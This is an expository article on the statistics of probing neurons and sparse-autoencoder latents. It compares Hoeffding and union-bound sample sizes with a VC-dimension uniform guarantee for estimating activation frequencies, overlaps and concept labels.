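# How Many Inputs Are Needed to Describe What a Neuron Responds To

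## What it means to describe a neuron from a set of inputs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, find out by running many inputs through the network and recording when the neuron is active. Published estimates of how many inputs this takes range from a few thousand to many millions, mostly because researchers are estimating different quantities, so the terms need careful definition.

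### From inputs to a signature

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat a neuron as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to every input x. The neuron's inner workings hardly matter for this kind of experiment. An input is one item that the network receives: an image, a vector (a list of numbers), or a token of text (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Some neurons produce several numbers per input. For example, a neuron in a convolutional network, a common design for images, produces a map of values across the image, which researchers usually reduce to its average or maximum. The probing set is the set of inputs on which a researcher records the neuron, and N is the number of inputs in it.

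A neuron is active on an input when its value there exceeds a threshold. In the many networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, the natural threshold is zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) shows why this threshold is meaningful in OPT, a family of language models. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its value, to the state that the network carries forward, while an inactive neuron adds nothing. In other cases researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choice affects how often the neuron counts as active. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues count the top 5% of a neuron's values as active, which fixes the neuron's frequency at 5% in advance.

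A toy neuron receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The following record shows its output for six inputs.

| Input | (x₁, x₂) | 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 | f(x) | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 1) | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

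The last column, 0 1 1 0 0 1, is the neuron's activation signature. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) bases its method of comparing networks on such signatures. A signature omits the size of each response, so inputs 2 and 6 both get a one even though the response to input 6 is twice as large. Input 4 lands exactly on the threshold and counts as inactive. The average of the signature, 3/6 or 0.5, is the estimated activation frequency, written p̂.

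The true activation frequency p is the probability that the neuron is active on an input drawn from the distribution of interest. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then 2x₁ − x₂ is normal with variance 5 and exceeds 1 about 33% of the time, so p is about 0.33 for the toy neuron. The estimate of 0.5 is therefore too high by 0.17 through sampling error alone. In six fresh draws, this neuron would be active on three or more about 31% of the time.

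Nobody can do this sum for a real neuron, because the distribution is something like "text on the web", which researchers know only through samples. Geometry doesn't provide an easier method. Kutomanov notes that even the exact volume of a general many-sided region in high dimensions is #P-hard to compute, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by sampling inputs.

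p also depends on the distribution of inputs. If the average of x₁ moves from 0 to 1, the toy neuron is active 67% of the time, even though its weights haven't changed. Adding inputs therefore brings p̂ closer only to the frequency under the distribution they were drawn from.

### Error, confidence and Hoeffding's inequality

A researcher chooses the largest error to tolerate, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. An estimate meets the pair (ε, δ) if it lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the draw of the N inputs in the probing set, while the neuron and its p stay fixed.

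The inequality that turns ε and δ into a number of inputs dates from 1963. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of the original paper, limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded quantities lands far above its expected value; applying the limit in both directions covers misses of either sign. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, a set of course notes, work it through for the error rate of a classifier, which is an average of zeros and ones just as an activation frequency is. For N independent inputs it reads

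P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

In words, the chance of missing by ε or more shrinks exponentially as inputs accumulate, at a speed that depends on the square of ε. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For one neuron, an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives ln(40) / 0.005 = 738 inputs, or about 740. With the six inputs in the table, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.55 of the true value, which is almost no guarantee.

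The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights. A neuron with two incoming numbers and a neuron with ten thousand both need 738 inputs, because once a researcher has chosen a neuron, each input is like a toss of a coin with unknown bias. The formula also doesn't use p, so it somewhat overestimates how many inputs are needed. The usual normal approximation gives about 385 even at p = 0.5, the hardest case. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the formula's result from 738 to only 1,060, while cutting the error to 0.01 increases it to 18,445.

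The inputs must be independent, which neighbouring tokens from one document are not. Also, ε is an absolute error, so a tolerance of 0.05 is fine for a neuron active on a third of inputs but useless for a neuron active on one input in ten thousand.

Researchers usually study several neurons, and each estimate has its own chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is no more than the sum of these separate chances.

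P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ)

If each of ten neurons has a 5% chance of a bad estimate, the chance that any of the ten goes wrong is at most 50%. Allowing each neuron only a 0.5% chance keeps the total to at most 5%. This holds even if the failures aren't independent, which matters because researchers record every neuron on the same inputs, so one unlucky probing set can spoil many estimates together. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of any bad estimate among m neurons by 2me^(−2Nε²). This bound covers only the m neurons on the list, whereas Kutomanov's figure of about two million inputs comes from mathematics that covers every possible neuron.

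### Latents

Much recent work describes latents instead of neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity of the model's 512 neurons from a larger set of units (4,096 in their main run). A penalty during training keeps most of these units at zero on any given token. The units are the latents, which they call "features". A latent's value, like a neuron's, is a ReLU of a weighted sum, so signatures and frequencies are defined the same way for both.

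Latents tend to be easier to describe than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random from a much larger model, then asked a language model to explain each one and predict its activity on new text. The latents were clearly more predictable, and they also scored as more specific. Still, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that some latents in transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, fire on nearly the same tokens as a single neuron. For counting inputs, the difference that matters is that latents fire rarely, typically on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, according to Bricken and colleagues.

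### What people want to know about a neuron

Describing a neuron can mean finding how often it activates, how much it overlaps with another neuron, how well it fits a concept, what its strongest responses are, or whether it ever activates. Each goal has different requirements for the probing set.

Activation frequency distinguishes units that activate often from those that rarely do, and developers of sparse autoencoders use it to judge whether training went well. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives rates between 81.0% and 91.4% for five neurons of a language model over 512,000 tokens. If those tokens were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put each rate within about 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the reported decimals are slightly more precise than this bound supports. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense when its frequency exceeds 0.1, and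 computes frequencies for some of its autoencoders over 100 million tokens. That is far more tokens than are needed to decide whether a latent is dense, unless its frequency is very close to 0.1.

Overlap is used to match neurons across models. Two networks trained separately keep their neurons in unrelated orders, so merging or comparing them requires first working out which neurons correspond. Suppose a second neuron has the signature 0 1 0 0 1 1 on the six inputs above. Both neurons are active on inputs 2 and 6, and at least one is active on inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6. The Jaccard distance, which Kutomanov uses, is one minus the shared fraction, which here is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Inputs 1 and 4 activate neither neuron and are not counted, so the estimate uses fewer than all N inputs in a probing set, and far fewer when both neurons are rarely active.

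Studies of language models more often correlate the neurons' values. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, matched neurons across five separately trained copies of a small model using 5 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another copy beat a baseline by more than 0.5. The baseline came from a randomly rotated version of that copy's layer. At the last checkpoint, 5.71% of neurons qualified. They list the relatively small number of tokens as a limitation, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used 100 million for the same kind of matching. The result also depends a good deal on the cutoff, and using more tokens would not show which cutoff is right. The share of universal neurons is 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6.

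Labelling a neuron means finding a concept whose presence in an input goes along with the neuron's activity. A concept is a human-readable property, such as "dog", that an input has or lacks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two sets, the inputs that have the property and the inputs that activate the neuron, and counts a label as good when the two sets match. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gathers 18 ways to score the match from 19 studies and writes each as a function of two lists, the neuron's values and the concept's values on the same inputs.

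The choice of score affects both how good a label looks and how many inputs are needed to test it. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept is present on one input in a thousand, and the neuron is active on 5% of inputs, including nine-tenths of those with the concept. Neuron and concept agree on 95% of inputs, nearly always because both are absent, so the label looks excellent by this score. Intersection over union, the share of inputs with both among the inputs with at least one, is only 0.018, which makes the same label look worthless. Agreement uses every input, so 738 are enough for an error of 0.05. Intersection over union uses only the 5% of inputs where the neuron or the concept is present, and collecting 738 of those takes about 14,700 inputs. A wrong label can do harm, as in Yan and colleagues' example of a chest X-ray model in which a neuron that supposedly tracks lung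 opacity responds instead to markings particular to one hospital.

Many labels come from the strongest responses alone. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 receives the 15 responses on which a latent has its highest values and writes a label from what they share. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same practice with images and aims to improve on it. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages, so it gives no limit on these extremes. However large a probing set already is, doubling it with fresh independent inputs will replace half of the top 15 on average. The label need not change if the new examples resemble the old ones.

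The larger worry is that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can fit a single description better than the rest do. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens on which the latent's value exceeds 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Their labelling procedure therefore combines ten of the strongest examples with others from lower activation levels and some chosen at random, for a total of 49.

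Developers ask whether a neuron is ever active in order to find wasted units. Kutomanov asks this before comparing networks, because all neurons that stay inactive on the probing set have the same all-zero signature and can't be told apart. One activating input shows that a neuron can be active, but inactivity on a set of inputs doesn't prove that it never is, so working definitions of a "dead" unit differ. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a dead latent as one that never activates on any input, which testing a set of inputs cannot establish. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires only inactivity on the last 10 million recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues reset a latent after it had been inactive for 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million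 activations. Voita and colleagues found layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest they examined, in which more than 70% of neurons stayed inactive on over 20 million tokens. They left open whether those neurons can never activate or respond to patterns too rare to have appeared.

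## The case for two million inputs: a guarantee that covers every possible neuron

In April 2026 Kutomanov calculated that, for a layer of 2,048 neurons that each receive 512 numbers, a probing set of 2,054,825 inputs is enough to keep every neuron's estimated activation frequency within 0.05 of the truth with 99% confidence. For one neuron, Hoeffding's inequality gives only 1,060 inputs at the same error and confidence. Nearly all of the gap arises because the larger number comes from a bound that covers every possible neuron with 512 incoming numbers, whatever its weights, and not just the 2,048 in the layer.

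### A neuron as one side of a boundary

For the toy neuron f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), the weighted sum, including the constant, is zero along the line x₂ = 2x₁ − 1, and the neuron is active at every point below it. With three incoming numbers the boundary is a plane, and with 512 it is the equivalent flat surface in 512 dimensions. The region on one side of such a surface is called a half-space. Kutomanov calls the half-space where a neuron is active its activation region and treats it as the neuron's real identity.

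There are good reasons to prefer the region to the weights. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's weights and constant by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the weights look quite different, but the region and the network's output stay the same. Small changes to the weights also tilt or shift the boundary only a little. To remove the arbitrary scale, Kutomanov rescales each neuron so that the squares of its weights add up to one. The size of the constant then equals the distance from the origin to the boundary, which is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the toy neuron.

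In practice the activation signature stands in for the region, and its share of ones estimates the region's probability.

In a deep layer, the incoming numbers are the outputs of the layer below, so the half-space lies in the space of those outputs rather than of pixels or words. The theory still applies because it holds for any distribution of incoming vectors, as long as the vectors are drawn independently.

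### VC dimension

A union bound can't be applied directly to all possible neurons, because there are infinitely many half-spaces. But on a finite set of points, many half-spaces produce the same signature, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that counting the different signatures is enough. The VC dimension, named after them, measures how fast that count grows.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the VC dimension through shattering. A family of yes/no rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with ones and zeros, some rule in the family produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

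Three points that form a triangle in the plane have 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A line can separate any one corner from the other two, and either side of the line can be the active one, which gives the six labellings with one or two points labelled 1. A line that misses the triangle gives the remaining two labellings, where all three points have the same label. Half-planes therefore shatter these three points.

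For any four points, half-planes fail to produce at least one of the 16 possible labellings. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross, so half-planes produce only 14 of the 16 labellings. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore three, one more than the number of coordinates.

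The same pattern holds in d dimensions. Half-spaces can shatter the d + 1 points made up of the origin and the d unit vectors, each of which has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For any chosen subset of these points, a neuron can have a weight of 1 for each unit vector in the subset and −1 for each one outside it, with a constant of ½ if the origin is in the subset and −½ if it isn't. The neuron's sum is then positive for every point in the subset and negative for the others, so it activates only on the subset.

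No set of d + 2 points can be divided in every possible way by half-spaces. This follows from Radon's theorem, which Chan (2020) states in a set of lecture slides. The theorem says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing them) intersect. A half-space that contained one group and excluded the other would keep the hulls apart, so no such half-space exists. For a neuron with 512 incoming numbers, the VC dimension is d + 1 = 513.

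Beyond that size, the number of signatures grows much more slowly than the number of labellings. Sauer's lemma limits a family of VC dimension D to at most (en/D)^D signatures on n points, once n is at least D (proved in the lecture notes *Vapnik-Chevronenkis Theory*, Scott, Sharma and colleagues, 2014). For 100 points in the plane, that is at most about 744,000 signatures, out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) labellings.

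### Why the number of incoming numbers matters

A guarantee for all neurons depends on the number of weights, even though Hoeffding's inequality doesn't. To see why, consider an artificial example in which the incoming vector is equally likely to be any of the 513 points just described, each of which is the origin or a unit vector. In a probing set of 738 inputs, some of these points turn up more often than expected and others less often. Half-spaces can pick out any subset of the points, so some neuron is active on exactly the over-represented ones. Its estimated frequency of activation is too high by about 0.34.

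For a neuron chosen before the draw, 738 inputs still give an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Somebody could find the neuron with the error of 0.34 only by looking at the draw. In this example, it takes about 33,000 inputs to bring the largest error over all half-spaces down to 0.05, and the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to the number of points that half-spaces can shatter.

A uniform guarantee protects against this kind of choice. The usual proof introduces a hypothetical second probing set of the same size. If some half-space has a badly wrong frequency on the first set, its frequencies on the two sets probably differ noticeably. The proof can therefore compare these two frequencies instead of using the unknown true frequency, so only the 2N inputs in the two sets matter. On those inputs, the half-spaces have at most (2eN/(d + 1))^(d + 1) different signatures. Hoeffding's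 inequality bounds the chance of failure for each signature, and the union bound adds up these chances.

### Solving for N

Kutomanov's formula for a layer with d incoming numbers and m neurons is

N ≥ (1/ε²) [ (d + 1) ln(2eN/(d + 1)) + ln(2m/δ) ].

The first term in the bracket is the logarithm of the number of signatures that half-spaces can have on 2N inputs. The second term accounts for the confidence and the number of neurons in the layer.

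N appears on both sides, so the solution has to come from repeated substitution. With d = 512, m = 2,048, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the factor 1/ε² is 400 and ln(2m/δ) is ln(409,600), or 12.92. The condition becomes

N ≥ 400 [ 513 ln(2eN/513) + 12.92 ].

With a first guess of one million, the logarithm is 9.268, and multiplying it by 513 gives about 4,755. Adding 12.92 and multiplying the sum by 400 gives about 1,907,000. Putting each result back into the right-hand side gives about 2,039,500, then 2,053,300, then 2,054,700. Each round removes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap, and the sequence settles at 2,054,825.

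At the solution, the dimension term supplies about 5,124 of the bracket's 5,137, so the number of neurons and the confidence hardly matter. Doubling the layer to 4,096 neurons adds only about 300 inputs, and cutting the permitted chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% adds about 1,000. Each additional incoming number adds about 4,000, and doubling d to 1,024 brings the total to about 4.10 million, almost exactly double. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the total more, to about 9.47 million. That is more than the fourfold increase that 1/ε² alone would produce, because a larger probing set also allows more signatures.

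Kutomanov's test case is much smaller, with 32 neurons that each receive two numbers. At the same error and confidence, the condition is N ≥ 400 [ 3 ln(2eN/3) + 8.76 ], which requires 15,823 inputs. The dimension term, 3 ln(2eN/3), accounts for 30.8 of the 39.6 in brackets, so the number of neurons and the confidence have some influence here.

### An unnecessary union bound

The second term includes an unnecessary correction for the number of neurons. Kutomanov presents the VC bound as a bound for a single neuron "with VC-dimension d" and then applies the union bound to cover all 2,048. But VC dimension is a property of a family of rules. The family here is all half-spaces, which has VC dimension 513, and the guarantee already covers every half-space, including every neuron in the layer.

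Removing the correction saves only about 3,400 inputs in the larger example, less than 0.2% of the total, and reduces the requirement in the test case from 15,823 to about 14,300. The mistake changes the totals only slightly, but it affects how to interpret them. A family containing one fixed neuron has a VC dimension of zero, because a single rule can't give the same point two labels. A fixed list of 2,048 neurons has a VC dimension of at most 11, since shattering 12 points would take 4,096 different rules. For measuring just those 2,048 neurons, 2,585 inputs are enough, provided the neurons are chosen before the inputs are drawn.

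The uniform guarantee is worth the extra inputs when the neurons depend on the probing set, which can easily happen. In Kutomanov's test, the two networks learned to classify points using 80% of a sample of 16,000, and the whole sample later served as the probing set. Training had therefore already adjusted the neurons to most of the inputs used to measure their frequencies, so a guarantee for neurons fixed in advance doesn't strictly apply. A guarantee for all half-spaces avoids that problem, but it doesn't strictly apply here either, because Kutomanov spread the points evenly over a square by design and did not draw them independently.

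In deeper layers, the guarantee covers any change to a neuron's own weights and constant, but not changes to the layers below it. If training changes those layers, the same images or texts produce different incoming vectors, and half-spaces in one fixed space no longer describe the neuron's behaviour on the original inputs. Covering such changes would require a larger family with a higher VC dimension.

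### How much depends on the constants

Kutomanov gives only approximate constants for the formula, about 1 in front of the bracket and about 2e and 2 inside the logarithms, yet states the result to seven digits. Other published versions of the same guarantee use different constants, which change the answer far more than the number of neurons does.

The classical inequality appears in Lhaut, Sabourin and Segers (2021), in *Uniform concentration bounds for frequencies of rare events*. Writing S(2N) for the largest number of signatures on 2N points, it reads

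P(some half-space has |p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 4 S(2N) e^(−Nε²/8).

Solving this for N gives a factor of 8/ε² in front of the bracket, where Kutomanov has 1/ε². If we use Sauer's lemma to bound S(2N), the result for 512 incoming numbers is about 20 million inputs.

Lhaut and colleagues also prove a sharper version. The classical proof splits the permitted error equally between the first probing set and the imaginary second one. Their proof allows an unequal split, which lowers the leading factor to roughly 2/ε² and the requirement to about 4.5 million inputs, still more than twice Kutomanov's figure.

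Versions written for teaching can be much looser. Scott and colleagues state the theorem directly for the frequencies of sets, the form activation regions need, but with a factor of 32/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a short proof that first limits the average size of the worst error, then converts this limit into a probability using a crude general inequality. This conversion makes the required number of inputs grow with 1/δ², so 99% confidence takes an extremely large number of inputs. They note that their bound isn't the tightest possible.

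All the numbers below are for an error of at most 0.05 on every half-space in 512 dimensions at once, with 99% confidence.

| Version of the guarantee | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Short proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | about 21 billion |
| Factor 32/ε², in Scott and colleagues | about 86 million |
| Classical factor 8/ε², in Lhaut and colleagues | about 20 million |
| Sharper version, in Lhaut and colleagues | about 4.5 million |
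| Kutomanov's formula | 2,054,825 |
| Rate without the logarithm, constant set to 1 | about 207,000 |

The last row needs some care. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also state a stronger theorem, in which the logarithm of N disappears. The number of inputs that guarantees an error of ε for a family of VC dimension D lies between C₁ and C₂ times

(D + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

With D = 513 this expression is about 207,000, of which the dimension accounts for 205,000. But the theorem doesn't specify the constants C₁ and C₂, so 207,000 indicates the scale and isn't a safe sample size. The methods that remove the logarithm tend to introduce large constants. Lhaut and colleagues left out a bound of this type because it was inaccurate at realistic sample sizes.

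The theorem's lower limit shows that, for some distributions, the required number of inputs must grow at least as fast as D/ε². Kutomanov describes VC bounds as often conservative in practice, which is fair for the constants and for most real distributions. But a guarantee for all half-spaces under all distributions still requires more inputs as the number of incoming numbers grows.

Of the bounds with known constants, the sharper one by Lhaut and colleagues gives the most defensible number, about 4.5 million inputs. Two million may well be enough, and is far more than enough in the example with 513 equally likely points, but the explicit bounds in the table don't prove it.

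### Rarely active neurons and overlaps

The guarantee allows an absolute error of 0.05, so the estimate for a neuron that is active on 1% of inputs could be anywhere from 0% to 6%.

Estimates from the data are usually much more accurate than the guarantee requires. Among 2,054,825 independent inputs, a neuron that responds to about 1% of inputs would be active about 20,500 times. If a researcher had chosen that neuron in advance, the estimate of that rate would be within about 0.00014 of the true value with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker because it uses one error limit for all neurons, whether they are active often or rarely.

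Lhaut and colleagues developed tighter bounds for rare events, using the fact that only about Np of the N inputs carry information about a region with probability p. For a family of sets that all lie within one region of probability 1%, their best bound limits the error to about 0.0077 at two million inputs and 99% confidence. This is a sixfold improvement on 0.05, but a set with a true frequency of 1% could still have an estimate anywhere between about 0.2% and 1.8%. Requiring a single region is also restrictive, because the rarely active neurons of a layer may respond to quite different inputs, in which case no small region contains all their half-spaces.

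The Jaccard distance between two neurons also depends on how often they are active together, which a guarantee for each neuron's own frequency doesn't cover.

The guarantee can be extended to pairs of half-spaces. Scott and colleagues set an exercise to show that intersecting sets from two families produces at most as many signatures as the product of the two families' counts. For these pairs, this doubles the dimension term. Kutomanov's formula then gives about 4.4 million inputs to estimate the joint frequency of every possible pair to within 0.05.

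Even this guarantee barely constrains the Jaccard distance. Suppose that two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs and both are active on 5%. At least one is active on 15%, so the distance is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. The permitted error of 0.05 in the joint frequency could make the neurons appear never to be active together, giving a distance of 1, or to be active on exactly the same inputs, giving a distance of 0. Comparing neurons with these frequencies requires a much smaller ε, and the number of inputs needed rises a little faster than 1/ε².

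### Joint on/off patterns

Kutomanov notes that the guarantee also doesn't cover joint on/off patterns, the combinations of active and inactive neurons that inputs produce in a layer. The whole layer behaves as a single linear function on all incoming vectors that share a pattern, so a researcher might want a probing set that contains an example of every pattern. Accurate frequencies for individual neurons don't ensure this.

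In two dimensions the patterns are easy to count. Each neuron's boundary is a line, and each region between the lines has its own pattern. A new line gains one region for every line it crosses, plus one, so 32 lines cut the plane into at most

1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529

regions. The 16,000 points in Kutomanov's test outnumber these regions by about 30 to one. Some regions may be thin slivers, however. If a region holds one part in 16,000 of the total probability, 16,000 independent inputs miss it about 37% of the time.

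No feasible set of inputs can cover every region in the larger layer. The maximum number of regions that 2,048 boundaries can create in 512 dimensions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(2048, i) for i from 0 to 512, which is more than 10⁴⁹⁸. Two million inputs can reach at most two million of them. Real inputs may be concentrated in a tiny fraction of these regions, but the VC guarantee doesn't show how large that fraction is or how much of it a probing set has reached.

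## The case for a few thousand inputs: a guarantee for the neurons at hand

Researchers usually study a network after training, so its weights are fixed before they draw a probing set. Each neuron therefore has a single true activation frequency, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. For the layer of 2,048 neurons, this argument reduces the number of inputs required from about two million to 2,585.

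Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the chance of any bad estimate among m neurons to 2me^(−2Nε²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With m = 2,048, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(409,600), or 12.92, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 2,585 inputs. Kutomanov's figure for the same layer, error and confidence is 2,054,825, nearly 800 times as large. For the small test case of 32 neurons, the logarithm is ln(6,400), or 8.76, which gives 1,753 inputs, compared with 15,823 from the VC formula.

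For the larger layer, both input counts give the same guarantee for its 2,048 neurons. The extra two million inputs only extend that guarantee to neurons the layer doesn't contain.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, draw the same distinction in a related problem. They replace the activity in one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then use the altered model to bound the original model's average prediction error. They choose a pool of latents on one set of text and measure on another, so the pool doesn't depend on the second set and Hoeffding's inequality is enough. They also derive a bound that holds for every pool of the same size at once, which they call "not statistically necessary" for ordinary testing on held-out text and use as a stress test.

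### Why the number of incoming numbers drops out

The VC formula depends on how many numbers each neuron receives only through the count of signatures that half-spaces can produce. The logarithm of that count is about 5,124 in the larger example. A list of 2,048 neurons has at most 2,048 signatures, however many numbers each neuron receives, and the logarithm of 2,048 is only 7.6.

The number of inputs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons adds only 139 inputs, and a list of a million neurons needs 3,823. The union bound would reach 2,054,825 inputs only for a list of about 10⁴⁴⁶⁰ neurons.

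In the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, Sutherland (2025) points out that every family of models used in practice is finite, because computers have limited memory. If a computer stores 512 weights and a constant in 16 bits each, a neuron takes up 8,208 bits, so at most 2⁸²⁰⁸ different neurons are possible. A union bound over all of them shows, without any VC theory, that about 1.14 million inputs are enough for a uniform guarantee at the same error and confidence. Two million inputs are therefore enough for neurons stored this way.

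The number of inputs required again grows with the dimension, since each extra weight adds 16 bits and therefore about 2,200 inputs. The method is also crude because, as Sutherland notes, a union bound treats two models that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as entirely separate, even though their errors are almost the same. Storing each weight in 32 bits would raise the requirement to about 2.3 million inputs, although the extra digits hardly move any neuron's boundary.

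### When the uniform guarantee is needed

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent values, and training on the probing set breaks that independence. As Sutherland explains, a model fitted to a sample depends on every item in it, so its result on the first item depends partly on all the others. Chan writes in his slides that if the model is chosen after looking at the data, "then Hoeffding is invalid".

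The uniform guarantee is one remedy. Another, which needs fewer inputs, is to record the neurons only on inputs that were not used in training. Kutomanov's small test had 3,200 such inputs, well above the 1,753 needed for one layer. If they had been independent draws, the measured frequencies of all 64 neurons in the two networks would have been within 0.04 of the true values with 99% confidence.

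A researcher can look at the results before choosing which neuron to write about. The estimate for the most active neuron in a recorded layer, for example, is still valid, because the union bound covers all 2,048 estimates together. The guarantee fails for units that the researcher builds from the recorded activity, such as by training a sparse autoencoder on it, because the union bound included only the original neurons. Testing the new units on a fresh probing set restores the guarantee.

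When fresh inputs are scarce, as with medical images, researchers may reuse the same ones many times, choosing each question after seeing earlier results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that, with a suitable estimation method, one sample of n items can give accurate estimates for a number of averages that grows exponentially with n, even when analysts choose the averages in this way. This guarantee falls between one for a fixed list and one for all half-spaces, but it requires the special method.

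A standard probing set for networks that nobody has built yet is a harder case. If developers train their networks without the set, the new neurons are independent of it, and only their number matters. For a million layers of 2,048 neurons each, 5,348 inputs are enough. The uniform guarantee is needed if developers may train or adjust them on the set, or if nobody can put a limit on the number of neurons. Even then, it covers only neurons that receive the published vectors directly.

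Kutomanov acknowledges that the bound is conservative but still recommends about two million inputs. For a saved network and fresh, independent inputs, 2,585 is the appropriate number.

### Choosing a concept as learning in reverse

Labelling a neuron, unlike measuring frequencies, requires choosing among alternatives. Yan and colleagues describe labelling as machine learning in reverse. In ordinary learning, people supply labels, such as "cat", and a developer searches for a network whose output matches them. In labelling, a researcher starts with a neuron and searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches its activity.

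The search carries the same risk as training, because the concept with the highest score may have got that score by chance. If 1,000 unrelated concepts each agree with a neuron on exactly half of all inputs, the best of them will typically agree with it on about 56% of a probing set of 738 inputs.

The theorem that Yan and colleagues prove deals with this by making every estimate on the list accurate at once. It assumes a finite list of concepts and independent inputs. Let r(δ) be an error limit that holds for one concept with probability at least 1 − δ. For a list C of |C| concepts, all the estimated scores lie within r(δ/|C|) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. This is again a union bound, now over concepts instead of neurons. When the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, Hoeffding's inequality gives

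r(δ/|C|) = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2N) ).

For 1,000 concepts, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(40,000), or 10.60, and N is 2,120. For a list of 20,000 English words, which Yan and colleagues use when measuring running time, N is 2,719. Scoring 1,000 concepts on every neuron in a layer of 2,048 takes 3,645 inputs.

A corollary is that the concept with the highest estimated score has a true score at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. The bound is 2r because the chosen concept's estimate may be too high by r while the best concept's estimate is too low by r. If r = 0.05 and the best true score is 0.80, the chosen concept's true score is at least 0.70. Guaranteeing a true score within 0.05 of the best requires reducing r to 0.025, which takes four times as many inputs, or about 8,480.

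The guarantee requires a list of candidate labels that doesn't depend on the probing set. A label that a language model writes after seeing a neuron's strongest responses doesn't come from such a list. One solution is to treat every possible label as a candidate. If labels have ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000, and a fixed rule decides whether a label applies to an input, about 20,500 inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy of every label. A simpler solution, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends, is to test labels on different data from the data used to write them. With one finished label for each of 2,048 neurons, this test takes 2,263 fresh inputs at 95% confidence.

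The bound is also conservative because it treats all concepts as unrelated, which Yan and colleagues list as a limitation. Errors in the scores for "dog" and "poodle" will tend to occur together, so a bound that used such relations could require fewer inputs.

### How many inputs each score needs

The error limit r depends on the score. Accuracy uses every input, while three other common scores use only some of them. Among inputs with the concept, recall is the share that activate the neuron. Among inputs that activate the neuron, precision is the share that have the concept. Intersection over union, or IoU, uses the inputs that activate the neuron, have the concept, or both. For these three scores, Yan and colleagues keep Hoeffding's formula but replace N with the number of inputs each score uses.

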